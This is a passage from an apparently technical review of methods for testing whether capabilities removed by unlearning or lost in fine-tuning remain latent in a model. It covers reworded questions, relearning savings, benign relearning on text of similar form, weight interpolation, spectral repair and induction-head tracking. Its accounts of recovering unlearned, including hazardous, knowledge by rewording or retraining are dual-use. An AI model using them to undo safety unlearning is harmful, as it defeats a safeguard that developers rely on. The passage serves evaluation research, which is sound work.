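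Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with 87.5% for what they call the "unprotected base model", presumably the model before unlearning. They don't give a rate for a model that never learned about the two authors, so it is hard to say how much knowledge the rewording recovered. The 75% would be about three-quarters of the way from such a model's score to 87.5% if that score were 40%, but less than a third of the way if it were 70%. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) includes such a baseline, comparing unlearned models with one retrained from scratch without the removed data.

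A model that had never learned the facts would probably score well above zero, because some of the answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a reworded question recovers the birthplace, Kuwait City, of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Another question asks whether he is male or female. The automatic scoring also gave credit for some wrong answers. One of the paper's researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the scoring on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that it had counted as recoveries, including one that gave the author's parents entirely different occupations. The third was a correct answer that it narrowly missed.

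Other replies are hard to explain as guesses. One model reproduced almost word for word a sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's training in sociology had shaped their son's writing. So some of the removed facts clearly survived, although the recovery rate doesn't show what share.

Testers can also score each fact instead of each reply. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses direct questions, indirect questions and reversed questions, which give the answer and ask what it refers to. It treats a fact as forgotten only if none of these questions reveals it. This standard is sensible for anyone worried about leaks, but it makes a naive baseline even more important, because a model with a 20% chance of guessing a fact from any one wording has an 83% chance of guessing it at least once in eight independent attempts.

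Translating the questions recovered very little. Gupta and colleagues asked the unlearned models the same questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks under their test. The rate was 10% in German for all four methods and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But the test measured how many words a reply shared with the reference answer, so it would have missed correct replies in other languages if the researchers compared them with an English reference. They also don't report how well the model answered the translated questions before unlearning. It had learned the facts in English, and may never have been able to answer in Arabic or Japanese.

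## Testing by retraining and measuring the savings

If no prompt brings back a faded capability, a tester can retrain the model on it and measure how much training the model needs to recover it. Retraining can restore abilities that prompting can't, and the amount needed is a measure of how much of the earlier learning is left. The result depends on several choices the tester makes beforehand, starting with the retraining data.

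### Choosing the retraining data

The obvious data for retraining is examples of the lost capability, which show how much training it takes to restore the capability fully compared with teaching it to a model that never had it. The tester can instead retrain on text that doesn't contain what was lost, as in Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts. If that restores nothing, the tester may only have chosen the wrong text.

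Researchers disagree about which retraining text best recovers forgotten answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that the text's topic matters most, which it traces to a 2025 unlearning benchmark, BLUR. One BLUR test takes models trained to forget the Harry Potter books and retrains them on passages about Harry Potter, passages about wizards and magic in general, or "Lorem ipsum", a mock Latin filler text. The BLUR paper reported that more of the old answers came back when the text's topic was closer to the books.

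Yoon and colleagues identified two problems with this comparison. Each model trained for one pass over its text, but the texts differed in length, so some models got more updates than others. The benchmark also measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery rose and fell during training. In a test on hazardous knowledge, recovery from general biology text overtook recovery from more closely related text after two steps.

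They repeated the tests with the same number of steps for every text and compared the best scores. The advantage of closely related text largely disappeared, and in the Harry Potter test the filler worked about as well as the other two texts. But comparing best scores favours whichever curve fluctuates most. The score also counted words shared with the original model's answers, so it could have risen simply because the model was writing normal sentences again.

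Their next experiment, which gave a clearer result, used the same 200 invented authors as Gupta and colleagues. They trained a model to forget ten of them, then tested it with questions that gave details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as which city they were born in. The other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test questions.

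After 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even after many updates. Retraining on questions with similar wording began to restore them after a few updates, and it also worked better with two other unlearning methods. This is surprising because only the questions about the same authors contained the missing names. A model that had never learned about the ten authors gave none of their names after either kind of retraining, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

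A tester who had tried only text on the same topic would have concluded that the names were gone. A better test therefore uses several kinds of text, including some with the same form as the lost material but different content.

### Setting up the runs

The tester must next decide whether to keep Adam's running averages from the earlier training. At common settings, the average of the gradients mostly reflects the last 10 steps, and the average of their squares mostly reflects the last 1,000. If the tester keeps these averages, the first retraining steps will partly continue the training that removed the ability.

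Starting every model with a new optimiser, as Zhou did, avoids this. It also matches the situation of most outsiders, who can download a model's weights but not its optimiser state. But a new Adam optimiser moves almost every weight by the full learning rate on the first step, however small the gradient, which can disturb the model. Raising the learning rate gradually from near zero reduces this disturbance. Keeping the old state makes sense when testing what would happen if the original run continued on different data.

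The tester should then fix the threshold for success before seeing any results. Zhou used 384 of 576 invented facts to choose the settings and the other 192 only for the final measurements. The threshold was a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer, the highest value reached by at least 70% of the facts the model had once learned and at least 70% of those it had not.

These invented results show how the choice of threshold can reverse the verdict:

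| Retraining steps | Accuracy of the tested model | Accuracy of the naive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 60% | 15% |
| 200 | 70% | 35% |
| 400 | 78% | 60% |
| 600 | 82% | 80% |
| 800 | 85% | 90% |
| 1,200 | 90% | 94% |

With a threshold of 60%, the tested model takes 100 steps and the naive model 400, so savings are 75% and the capability looks suppressed. If the threshold is 90%, the tested model takes 1,200 steps and the naive model 800, so savings are −50% and the capability looks erased. Both calculations are correct, and they may differ because retraining quickly revives what was left of the ability, while a competing habit from later training slows the final improvement. The tester should report savings at several thresholds and show both models' full curves.

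The tester also needs to measure accuracy frequently. If the tester in this example checked only every 400 steps, both models would pass 60% at the first check, and savings would appear to be zero. Relearning is often fastest at the start, so it makes sense to check more often then. Zhou tested after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates. If accuracy fluctuates, the tester can require the model to stay above the threshold for several checks in a row.

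When some runs never reach the threshold, the median is a better summary than the average. Suppose three facts recover after 2, 3 and 4 updates and two others haven't recovered after 64. The average for the three that recovered is 3 updates, which makes relearning look faster than it was. The median of all five is 4, however long the last two would have taken. Like Song and colleagues, Zhou kept unrecovered facts in the analysis. Zhou estimated the median with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

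### A wrapper over an intact ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, both retrained networks and examined their internals. They trained small transformers, with about 3 million weights, on tasks such as counting how often a letter appears in a string. In one version, 99.9% of a task's examples were about the letter *a* and 0.1% were about *b*.

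They then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps to count only *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The network could get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding one. Afterward, it failed to count *b* in strings without that pattern, and it no longer gave correct answers when asked to count *a*.

Jain and colleagues proposed that the network could still count *a* and had learned a small transformation of the result, which they call a *wrapper*. To test this, they looked for the neurons whose removal should most improve its counting of *a*. When the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a* and made the network worse at the new task. They chose the neurons using the correct answers, so it would be useful to try the same procedure on a naive network, although deleting a few neurons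 is unlikely to create the ability to count.

They also trained linear probes to read the number of *a*s from the network's internal activity. The probes usually did about as well as they had before fine-tuning. Their accuracy fell only when the network had little earlier training with *b* and the fine-tuning used the higher of two learning rates, ten times the lower one. This fits Luo and colleagues' account, in which random drift destroys representations a hundred times as fast when the learning rate increases tenfold.

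Finally, they retrained the networks to count *a*. For comparison, they took a network that had learned to count *b* and taught it to count *a* for the first time. That network is a good control because it already had the general skill of counting.

Networks that had practised counting *b* extensively before fine-tuning began to count *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little practice took about 3,000 steps to count it perfectly, compared with 4,500 for the comparison network, a savings of about 33%. The same calculation gives savings of 78% to 98% for the networks with extensive practice, but this is probably too high because it uses the steps they took to start counting well, not perfectly.

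The networks with the lower savings had the same training history as those in which pruning revealed a wrapper. An ability can therefore be largely intact and still take a lot of training to restore. However, the comparison network became perfect only at the higher of two learning rates, so the 33% figure may not compare networks retrained at the same rate. Jain and colleagues kept the learning rate low during retraining to make it harder for the network to learn the ability again.

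They also tested language models with 91 million weights that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then retrained them on stories with twists. Two of the three fine-tuning methods left twists in 31% to 69% of the stories, so the ability had only partly faded. The third method trained the model on stories without twists even when the instructions asked for one, which lowered the share to 12%, the same as for the naive model, which had never trained on stories with twists.

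After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 56% of the stories from the models treated with the third method had twists, compared with 31% for the naive model. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% to 81% for the treated models and 44% for the naive model. By step 3,000, the naive model had caught up, at 81% compared with 75% to 81% for the treated models. There was almost no difference between the models at the start or the end, so measurements taken only at those points would have missed the gap in between.

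Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The gap between 44% and 31% could then be just two stories. The models' error in predicting stories with twists is stronger evidence, because during retraining it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the naive model never reached.

### Separating one fact from general familiarity

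Zhou gave invented facts different training histories in the same 1.5-billion-weight model to separate memory of a fact from familiarity with its names or with that kind of question. The model had learned the correct answer for some facts and a wrong answer for others. For the control facts, its training had included the subject and the answer but not the connection between them.

Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 other new facts. At step 100 of this training, when the old facts had faded the most, Zhou began retraining the model on the old facts, one at a time. The model had only partly forgotten them, as the odds of the correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high for these facts as for those whose connection it had never encountered.

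Because of this difference, Zhou compared how much each group improved from its own starting point. The improvement in a fact is the increase in the logarithm of the odds of the correct answer, averaged over the measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The savings are then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{g}_i^{\text{learned}} - \bar{g}_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of facts, and $\bar{g}_i^{\text{learned}}$ and $\bar{g}_i^{\text{control}}$ are the average improvements in fact $i$ when the model had and had not learned the connection. The result was 0.177, which means that the odds rose by about 19% more for the learned facts. The difference was positive in all three training runs.

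Facts with a wrong answer in their history improved no more than the control facts (a difference of −0.002), so practice at answering the question doesn't seem to explain the savings. The practice may still have helped a little, because interference from the wrong answer could have cancelled the benefit.

The learned facts started from a better position, which could also have affected how much they improved. When Zhou compared facts that started with similar odds, the savings were slightly larger, between 0.22 and 0.26. This adjustment is reliable only if the two groups' starting odds overlap enough.

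Comparing improvements is misleading if the model still remembers the facts well. Before the training on other facts, $S$ was −4.89, because the answers to the learned facts were already so probable that they had little room to improve. Between steps 50 and 250 of that training, $S$ stayed between 0.18 and 0.21, even as the difference in starting odds narrowed and widened again. How far the facts had faded was therefore a poor predictor of how much having learned them before would help with relearning.

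Zhou also converted the result into training steps, which gives savings of about 18%, similar to the 14% that Plantinga and colleagues found for the speech model. But a new fact took only 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn, so 18% corresponds to 0.69 of an update. Zhou tested after the second and fourth updates but not the third, and so had to estimate when the model crossed the threshold between them. In one of the three training runs, the uncertainty interval for the savings included zero. The difference in improvement is therefore better evidence of savings than the percentage.

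### Items that are too quick to learn

A single short fact or sentence is a poor test of savings because almost any model can learn it in a few updates. If a naive model needs four updates, a tester who counts whole updates can only find positive savings of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A difference of one update could change whether the item looks suppressed or erased.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, encountered this problem with a transformer of about 810,000 weights that had memorised an invented sentence. They edited different parts of the network to suppress the sentence, then retrained it on the same sentence until the probability of the memorised ending exceeded 0.9:

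| Part of the network edited | Steps to recover the sentence |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix, which sets what information attention passes on | 1 |
| Feedforward layers | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward layers | 3 |
| Embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers | 2 |

Rupa and Andy's results don't establish their conclusion that a sentence was never removed if it returns in one step, though it may be true. The unedited network could already complete the sentence and still counted as needing two steps, so differences of one step mean little. It also can't serve as a naive model, because it already knew the sentence. A network that had never encountered the sentence might have learned it in three steps too.

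In another test, they retrained the models, along with a network with random weights, on background text that didn't contain the sentence. Over 50 steps, the probability of the memorised ending stayed below 0.0026 in the edited network and below 0.016 in the random one. This gives no sign that the edited network had retained the sentence, but it doesn't show that the sentence was erased, because text of a different form might have brought it back, as Yoon and colleagues found with the authors' names.

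A tester can avoid the problem by retraining on many items together or lowering the learning rate until the naive model needs at least a few hundred steps to learn. Longer items also help, provided the model can't predict most of the text from the opening. If the capability is a single short fact, it is better to retrain on other facts the model lost in the same way and check whether the fact left out of retraining returns.

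## Testing by moving the weights back toward an earlier checkpoint

A tester who has a checkpoint from before an ability faded can look for the ability without any retraining. The tester moves the later weights part of the way back toward the earlier ones and checks whether the ability returns. The blended model has the weights

$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{earlier}} + a\,\theta_{\text{later}}$$

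where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $a$ runs from 0 to 1. Setting $a = 1$ gives the later model and $a = 0$ the earlier one, while $a = 0.75$ undoes a quarter of the change between them. This is *weight interpolation*, and it takes only one round of testing for each value of $a$.

The method became popular in 2022 as a way to repair models rather than test them. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT, which blends the weights of a pretrained image model with those of its fine-tuned version so that the resulting model performs better on unfamiliar kinds of images. That year, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues used the same blend in PAINT to add new tasks to a model without losing old ones.

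### Why a blend of two checkpoints works at all

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. If neuron 1 detects wings and neuron 2 detects beaks in one network, and the roles are swapped in the other, both neurons in the averaged network respond weakly to both features. Averaging a checkpoint with a later one from the same training run mostly avoids this problem because training changes neurons gradually, so a neuron that detected wings usually still does something similar later.

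Distance matters too. Fine-tuning often moves the weights only slightly relative to their size, and over a short distance a network's outputs change roughly in proportion to its weights. The halfway model then behaves like something between the two ends. To check this, a tester can measure the *loss barrier*:

$$B = \max_{a}\left[L(\theta(a)) - (1-a)\,L(\theta_{\text{earlier}}) - a\,L(\theta_{\text{later}})\right]$$

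Here $L$ is the loss on a task that both checkpoints do well. If $B$ is close to zero, the line between them crosses no region of high loss, and the checkpoints are *linearly connected*. If we picture training as movement along a valley floor, the floor between linearly connected checkpoints is nearly straight. Long training or a high learning rate can carry the weights around a bend, so that the line cuts through the valley wall, where the loss is higher.

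### Recovering the names of birds

In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) interpolated the weights of a model that matches photographs to text. They fine-tuned the model on photographs and names of 200 bird species, then tested it on 348 bird categories from another collection, none of them among the 200. For each photograph, the model had to pick the right name from the full list.

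| $a$ | Share of the weight change undone | Accuracy on the 200 target species | Accuracy on the 348 held-out categories | Share of the held-out loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 91.5% | 82.3% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 90.9% | 83.6% | 106% |
| 0 (pretrained) | 100% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 100% |

Undoing half the change in the weights recovered nearly all the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on the target species. Accuracy on those species never fell measurably below its level at either end, so there is no sign of a barrier. A second model, trained on names combined with descriptions of the birds, recovered 56% of the held-out accuracy it had lost at $a = 0.75$ and 86% at $a = 0.5$.

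Each model came from a single training run. Onda and colleagues used one pretrained model and one set of training photographs, and they tested only five values of $a$. The table is good evidence that this loss was reversible, but it can't show exactly where along the line the recovery happens.

In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) report broader evidence from object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of objects, the detectors put boxes on fewer objects of other kinds. Moving the weights a quarter of the way back to their values before fine-tuning made the detectors box more of these other objects. This happened in all three architectures tested, on two sets of training images and with five seeds each. It lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points.

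Part of this recovery came from *normalization statistics*, which gradient descent doesn't set. These are running averages of the mean and variance of each channel's activity, which some networks use to rescale that activity when the network is in use. Bui and colleagues tested them separately from the weights in one architecture. Recalculating the statistics on the new images, which is the usual advice, made no clear difference to accuracy on the new task but lowered coverage by 2.2 to 4.8 points. Moving them back toward their pretrained values closed most of the gap. A tester who interpolates only the trainable weights can therefore miss part of a recovery. Most transformers use normalization that stores no such averages, so this mainly affects other designs.

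### Keeping only the large parts of the weight change

Interpolation shrinks every part of the weight change equally, including the parts that hold the new skill. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tried to remove the harmful parts and keep the rest. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained versions and split it into simple patterns, as Palit and colleagues did when they removed the largest one:

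$$\Delta = W_{\text{later}} - W_{\text{earlier}} = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $s_i$ is a pattern's strength, and $v_i$ and $u_i$ are its input and output directions. The repair drops every pattern weaker than a threshold $\tau$ and adds the others back to the earlier weights:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{earlier}} + \sum_{s_i > \tau} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The threshold comes from the mathematics of random matrices. If a large matrix contains only random noise, the strengths of its patterns stay below a predictable limit, so a much stronger pattern probably came from training. Because few patterns are that strong, the median strength can be used to estimate the noise, and for a square matrix the threshold is about 2.86 times the median. In one matrix, the repair kept 30 of 3,072 patterns.

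Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two language models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on seven tasks each and tested the resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least that much. In the worst case, training on medical questions cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 1%. Spectral repair raised the mathematics accuracy to 82% and ordinary interpolation raised it to 86%, and both kept the model's new medical accuracy of about 75%.

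On average, spectral repair recovered 81% of the lost points and interpolation 76%, a difference within the reported uncertainty. On the four drops of 20 points or more, interpolation recovered more on average. Spectral repair was therefore not clearly better at showing whether an old ability could return, but it kept more of the unplanned gains on other benchmarks (73% versus 56%).

Abro and Tahir interpret the discarded patterns as noise left over from training because the patterns' strengths closely follow the distribution expected of a random matrix. But that comparison ignores the patterns' directions, which could still carry information. Replacing the discarded part with fresh random noise of the same strength would be a more direct test. If the old abilities collapse again by about as much, noise is enough to explain the damage.

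Each pattern is weak, but together they make up much of the change. In two of the three feedforward matrices in each layer, they accounted for about 93% of the squared size of the change on average, so in those matrices the repair is a large step back toward the pretrained model. The result can be described as either the fine-tuned model with its noise removed or the pretrained model with a small patch for the new task.

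### Importing an ability or uncovering it

Interpolating back to the earlier checkpoint must restore the ability at some point, because that checkpoint has it. This would happen even if the later weights retained nothing of the ability, so its return doesn't by itself show whether it was hidden in the later weights or came from the earlier ones. The same ambiguity affects every repair that uses the earlier checkpoint.

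Recovering a larger share of the loss than the share of the weight change undone is doubtful evidence that a skill was latent. A small move toward another checkpoint's weights can evidently import a large part of a skill. In the bird experiment, undoing 25% of the fine-tuning change recovered 57% of the loss. But adding 25% of that change to the pretrained model, which had not yet been fine-tuned on the target species, gave it 91% of the accuracy gain on them. If such disproportionate effects showed latency, that gain would have been latent in the pretrained model before it trained on those photographs. The gain is only 2.2 points, so the exact share is uncertain.

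This can happen because accuracy ignores the margin $m$ by which the right answer beats its strongest rival. Let $u = 1 - a$ be the share of the change undone. If the margin changes in proportion to the weights, then

$$m(u) = (1-u)\,m_{\text{later}} + u\,m_{\text{earlier}}$$

and the answer becomes correct once $u$ passes

$$u^{*} = \frac{-m_{\text{later}}}{m_{\text{earlier}} - m_{\text{later}}}$$

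Suppose the later model's margin is −1 and the earlier model's is +9. The answer becomes correct when only 10% of the change has been undone. Accuracy would return this early whether the later model still has the ability in suppressed form or has lost it and is choosing among answers it scores almost equally, so a tester should also report the margins.

For a better comparison, a developer could train two branches from the same starting checkpoint, one that learns the ability and then loses it, and another that never learns it. The tester would then mix the same share of weights from the checkpoint that had the ability into each branch's final model. If both models improve equally, the mixing has imported the ability. If the first improves much more, its weights probably retained something useful. The comparison will favour one model unless both are about equally far from the capable checkpoint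 and linearly connected to it.

#### Restoring one part at a time

Import is also a less likely explanation when restoring a small part of the earlier network brings the ability back, because the later weights must then supply the rest of the mechanism. Onda and colleagues ran a coarse version of this test on a model they had trained with a different method. Its accuracy at naming held-out birds fell from 76.1% at an earlier checkpoint to 70.8% at a later one. Restoring only the earlier image encoder, the half of the model that processes photographs, brought accuracy back to 76.1%, while restoring only the text encoder raised it to 71.2%.

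So the later text encoder still worked about as well as the earlier one for this purpose, and the loss was in the image encoder. The swap can't show whether the later image encoder had lost the ability or suppressed it, because it replaced the whole encoder. One of three further runs gave a similar but weaker result, and in the other two neither encoder clearly accounted for the loss.

Abro and Tahir's method can also be applied to some kinds of layer and not others. One model's accuracy on school mathematics had fallen from 93% to 57% after fine-tuning on pronoun puzzles. Repairing the feedforward layers raised it to 89%, while repairing the attention layers raised it only to 59%. Both repairs also covered the matrices that convert between tokens and internal activity. The fine-tuned attention layers could therefore still support nearly the original performance, and any missing part was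 elsewhere. Restoring individual feedforward layers could narrow down its location. If restoring one layer out of dozens were enough to recover the accuracy, it would be hard to argue that the earlier checkpoint had supplied the whole skill.

The normalization statistics in the detector study are an even smaller part, with only two numbers per channel. That is too little to hold much knowledge of particular objects, so any coverage that returns when only the statistics change must depend mostly on knowledge in the weights. This is the best evidence for uncovering in any of these interpolation studies, but it comes from only one architecture.

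#### Moving the same distance in another direction

A tester can also move the later weights the same distance in a random direction. If this restores the ability, the later weights must already have contained it, because a random change carries no information about the ability. This could happen if almost any change to the weights breaks the suppression.

If moving the weights in a random direction fails to restore the capability, the tester learns much less. This shows that recovery depends on the particular direction back to the checkpoint, which both explanations predict. Most random changes also have little effect on what a network does, so a random move of the same distance may alter the model's outputs less than the interpolation did. The tester should therefore also try random changes large enough to alter the outputs as much.

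Another comparison, averaging several later checkpoints, tests whether averaging helps by itself. When Bui and colleagues averaged checkpoints along a detector's fine-tuning run, they recovered no coverage, so the recovery from interpolation evidently required the pretrained weights.

### Repairs that use only the later weights

A repair that doesn't use the earlier checkpoint can't import the capability from it. Jain and colleagues made such a repair when they restored a network's ability to count by pruning a few of its neurons. This kind of repair may still teach or select the answers.

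Bui and colleagues found another example when they counted more of a detector's output. One architecture, YOLOX, produces 8,400 candidate boxes for each picture, and the main test considered only the 300 it ranked highest. Coverage on that test fell by 10.5 points after fine-tuning on one set of images and by 17.8 on another. When they counted all 8,400 boxes, coverage fell by only 0.8 and 2.4 points. Most of the missing boxes were still in the output, but the fine-tuned detector ranked them below the top 300.

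That result depends on counting a box as correct even if it overlaps the object only loosely. With a stricter requirement, about half the loss remained, because the boxes themselves had shifted. With 8,400 boxes, some will fit an object by chance, so it would also help to know how many objects the boxes cover in a detector that never learned to find them.

Onda and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned image encoders could still tell the held-out birds apart without using names. They assigned each photograph to the category whose other photographs had the closest average internal representation. In a run with a frozen text encoder, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.0% between an earlier and a later checkpoint, while accuracy at choosing the right name fell by 9.9 points. The later encoder therefore retained most of its ability to distinguish the birds, but its representations no longer matched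 their names as well. This doesn't show that the naming ability was intact, because the test used labelled photographs in place of names.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a less clear case. It keeps a fine-tuned language model's weights fixed and attaches a side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that adjusts the model's internal activity just before the output. A separate network generates the side network from the differences between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' activity on 150 prompts. In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the pretrained models' average score on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their specialised performance.

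An attachment this small can't store most of the knowledge in a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, which suggests that much of that knowledge was still in the fine-tuned weights. But Tang and colleagues trained the attachment on labelled examples of general tasks, so it may have taught the models how to do those tasks. It also uses the pretrained model's activity, which could carry some information about what was lost. Training the same kind of attachment for a naive model would show how much it can contribute by itself.

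### When interpolation fails or misleads

If a blended model doesn't recover a faded ability, the tester should first check whether the blend can still do ordinary tasks. A high loss barrier between the two checkpoints can make the blend bad at everything, including abilities that both checkpoints have. In that case the test gives no evidence about the faded ability. The tester could then try intermediate checkpoints, which are closer together and more likely to be connected without such a barrier.

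Interpolation also requires each weight in one model to have a counterpart in the other. Onda and colleagues did not interpolate the models trained with their structured method because those models had added components that the pretrained model lacks. The missing weights could be set to zero in the earlier model, but the blend would then also test the effect of fading out the new components.

The choice of earlier checkpoint also matters, because the starting checkpoint may never have had an ability that the model learned and lost during the same run. One example is the descriptive recognition that Onda and colleagues measured, in which the model matches birds to written features instead of names. On the held-out birds, the pretrained model scored 13.9%, the model fine-tuned on names and descriptions scored 15.1%, and the halfway blend scored 17.0%. The pretrained model scored lowest, so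 it can't have supplied the blend's higher level of skill. Some of the improvement may have been latent in the fine-tuned model, but averaging two models with different errors can also cancel some of those errors. Interpolating toward the checkpoint where the ability peaked would test a faded capability more directly, though it would bring back the objection that the earlier weights supplied the ability.

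Spectral repair keeps the strongest patterns in the weight change, so it can fail when one of those patterns caused the loss. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest pattern. The two results are compatible if many weak changes caused the losses that spectral repair reversed, and a shared shift caused the losses that Palit and colleagues reversed. A spectral filter would preserve such a shift, so a tester who used only that repair could wrongly conclude that the facts were gone.

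### Reading the recovery curve

Plotting performance against the share of the change undone gives more information than testing a single blended model. If the ability returns abruptly after a very small step back, the later model was close to being able to use it. This favours suppression, particularly if the same step does little for a naive model. If performance stays low until almost all the change has been undone, the later weights probably contributed little. Gradual recovery is harder to interpret, because blending could be steadily importing the ability from the earlier checkpoint, or many separately suppressed parts could be returning at different points.

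A sharp rise in accuracy can come from a modest improvement on each token, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a single abrupt change inside the network. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model must get every one right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 95%, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 11% to 60%. Plotting the average probability of each correct token would show the modest change behind what looks like a threshold in the accuracy curve.

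When an ability depends on several parts working together, it can recover slowly at first and faster near the earlier checkpoint. For example, if its strength is the product of two weights, both 1 in the earlier model and 0 in the later one, undoing half the change restores each weight to 0.5 but the product to only 0.25. If fine-tuning had set only one of the weights to 0, undoing half the change would restore half the ability. Late recovery is therefore consistent with an ability having lost several parts, and restoring those parts separately can show which ones the later model still has.

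## Looking for remaining parts of old mechanisms in later checkpoints

An earlier checkpoint can also show how the network used to perform a faded ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes how researchers usually analyse a finished mechanism and then measure how much of it existed at earlier checkpoints. For a faded ability, a tester who can identify the mechanism at its peak can instead measure how much of it remains at later checkpoints.

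A part of an abandoned mechanism may be gone, present but without effect, reused for something else, or still contributing to what remains of the old ability. No single measurement distinguishes all four cases.

| Fate of the part | What a tester would find |
|---|---|
| Gone | Its old activity is no more visible than in a naive model, and it no longer works in the earlier network |
| Present but without effect | Its old activity is still visible, or it still works in the earlier network, but removing it does no more harm than removing a random part |
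| Reused | Its activity has changed, and removing it harms a different ability |
| Still contributing | Removing it harms the old ability more than removing a random part |

Probes and attention patterns show whether the old activity is still visible. *Ablation* replaces a part's output with zeros or with its average to test whether the network depends on that part. Removing almost anything can do some harm, so the tester should also remove random parts of the same layer for comparison. If accuracy on the old ability is already zero, it can't fall further, so the tester should measure the probability of the correct answer instead.

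*Transplanting* means copying a part, or its activity, into a setting where the rest of the mechanism works. Putting an attention head from a later checkpoint into the earlier one tests whether the head can still perform its original function. A failed transplant is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the head may now require its input in a different form.

### Heads that stop doing induction

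An attention head gives every earlier position in the text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. These weights are the head's attention pattern, which a tester can read directly.

An *induction head* continues repeated sequences. After "Ada Lopez met a friend. Ada", it predicts "Lopez". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, "Lopez" and the second "Ada" have no information in common. A head in an earlier layer copies the identity of the preceding token into each position, so the position of "Lopez" also carries "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head can then find that position and copy "Lopez" from it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argues that such heads play a major role in in-context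 learning generally, beyond literal copying.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed induction heads through the training of three language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion weights but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu tested up to ten checkpoints of each model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained a token A immediately followed by a token B, and ended with A again. A head counted as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times the attention of a typical position.

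Induction appeared early in all three models, but the heads responsible changed. Of all the heads in the first or final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In OLMo, new heads joined the set and none dropped out. In OLMoE, the strongest early head fell from 165 times the typical attention to 3 times, and the second strongest fell from 156 times to 1.

Xu then removed groups of heads and measured how often the model still predicted B:

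| Heads removed | Change in accuracy when induction first appeared | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: heads that lost induction | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Pythia: final induction heads | – | −3.8 points |
| OLMoE: heads that lost induction | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 points | −4.3 points |

The heads that had lost induction made no difference by the end in Pythia but still mattered in OLMoE. A loss of 4 points is large here, because the final models predicted B only about 4% to 5% of the time. At such low accuracy, removing a single random set of heads can also shift the result by several points, so Xu compared each effect with four to eight random removals from the same layers:

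$$z = \frac{\text{effect of removing the chosen heads} - \text{average effect of random removals}}{\text{standard deviation of the random removals}}$$

For the heads that lost induction in Pythia, $z$ was +1.0, well within ordinary variation. For the final induction heads, it was −2.9.

The difference between the two models seems to come from what the heads turned into. All three of Pythia's became *attention sinks*, which attend heavily to the first token regardless of the text. One of OLMoE's heads also became a sink, and removing it reduced performance by only 0.3 points. OLMoE's two strongest heads became *duplicate-token heads*, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Removing just one of these reduced performance by 3.1 points ($z$ = −5.5), although that head no longer showed any induction pattern.

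Xu argues that finding the previous occurrence is itself a step in induction, so these heads moved to a different job within the same mechanism. Another OLMoE head supports this. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never showed an induction pattern, but removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points. The argument is plausible, but the two-step mechanism doesn't need a separate head for finding duplicates. Ablation shows that the model depends on these heads, but learning how would require tracing what they pass to later layers.

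The evidence is also limited, because each model comes from one training run and only OLMoE had heads that became duplicate-token heads. Another run of Pythia might produce such heads too.

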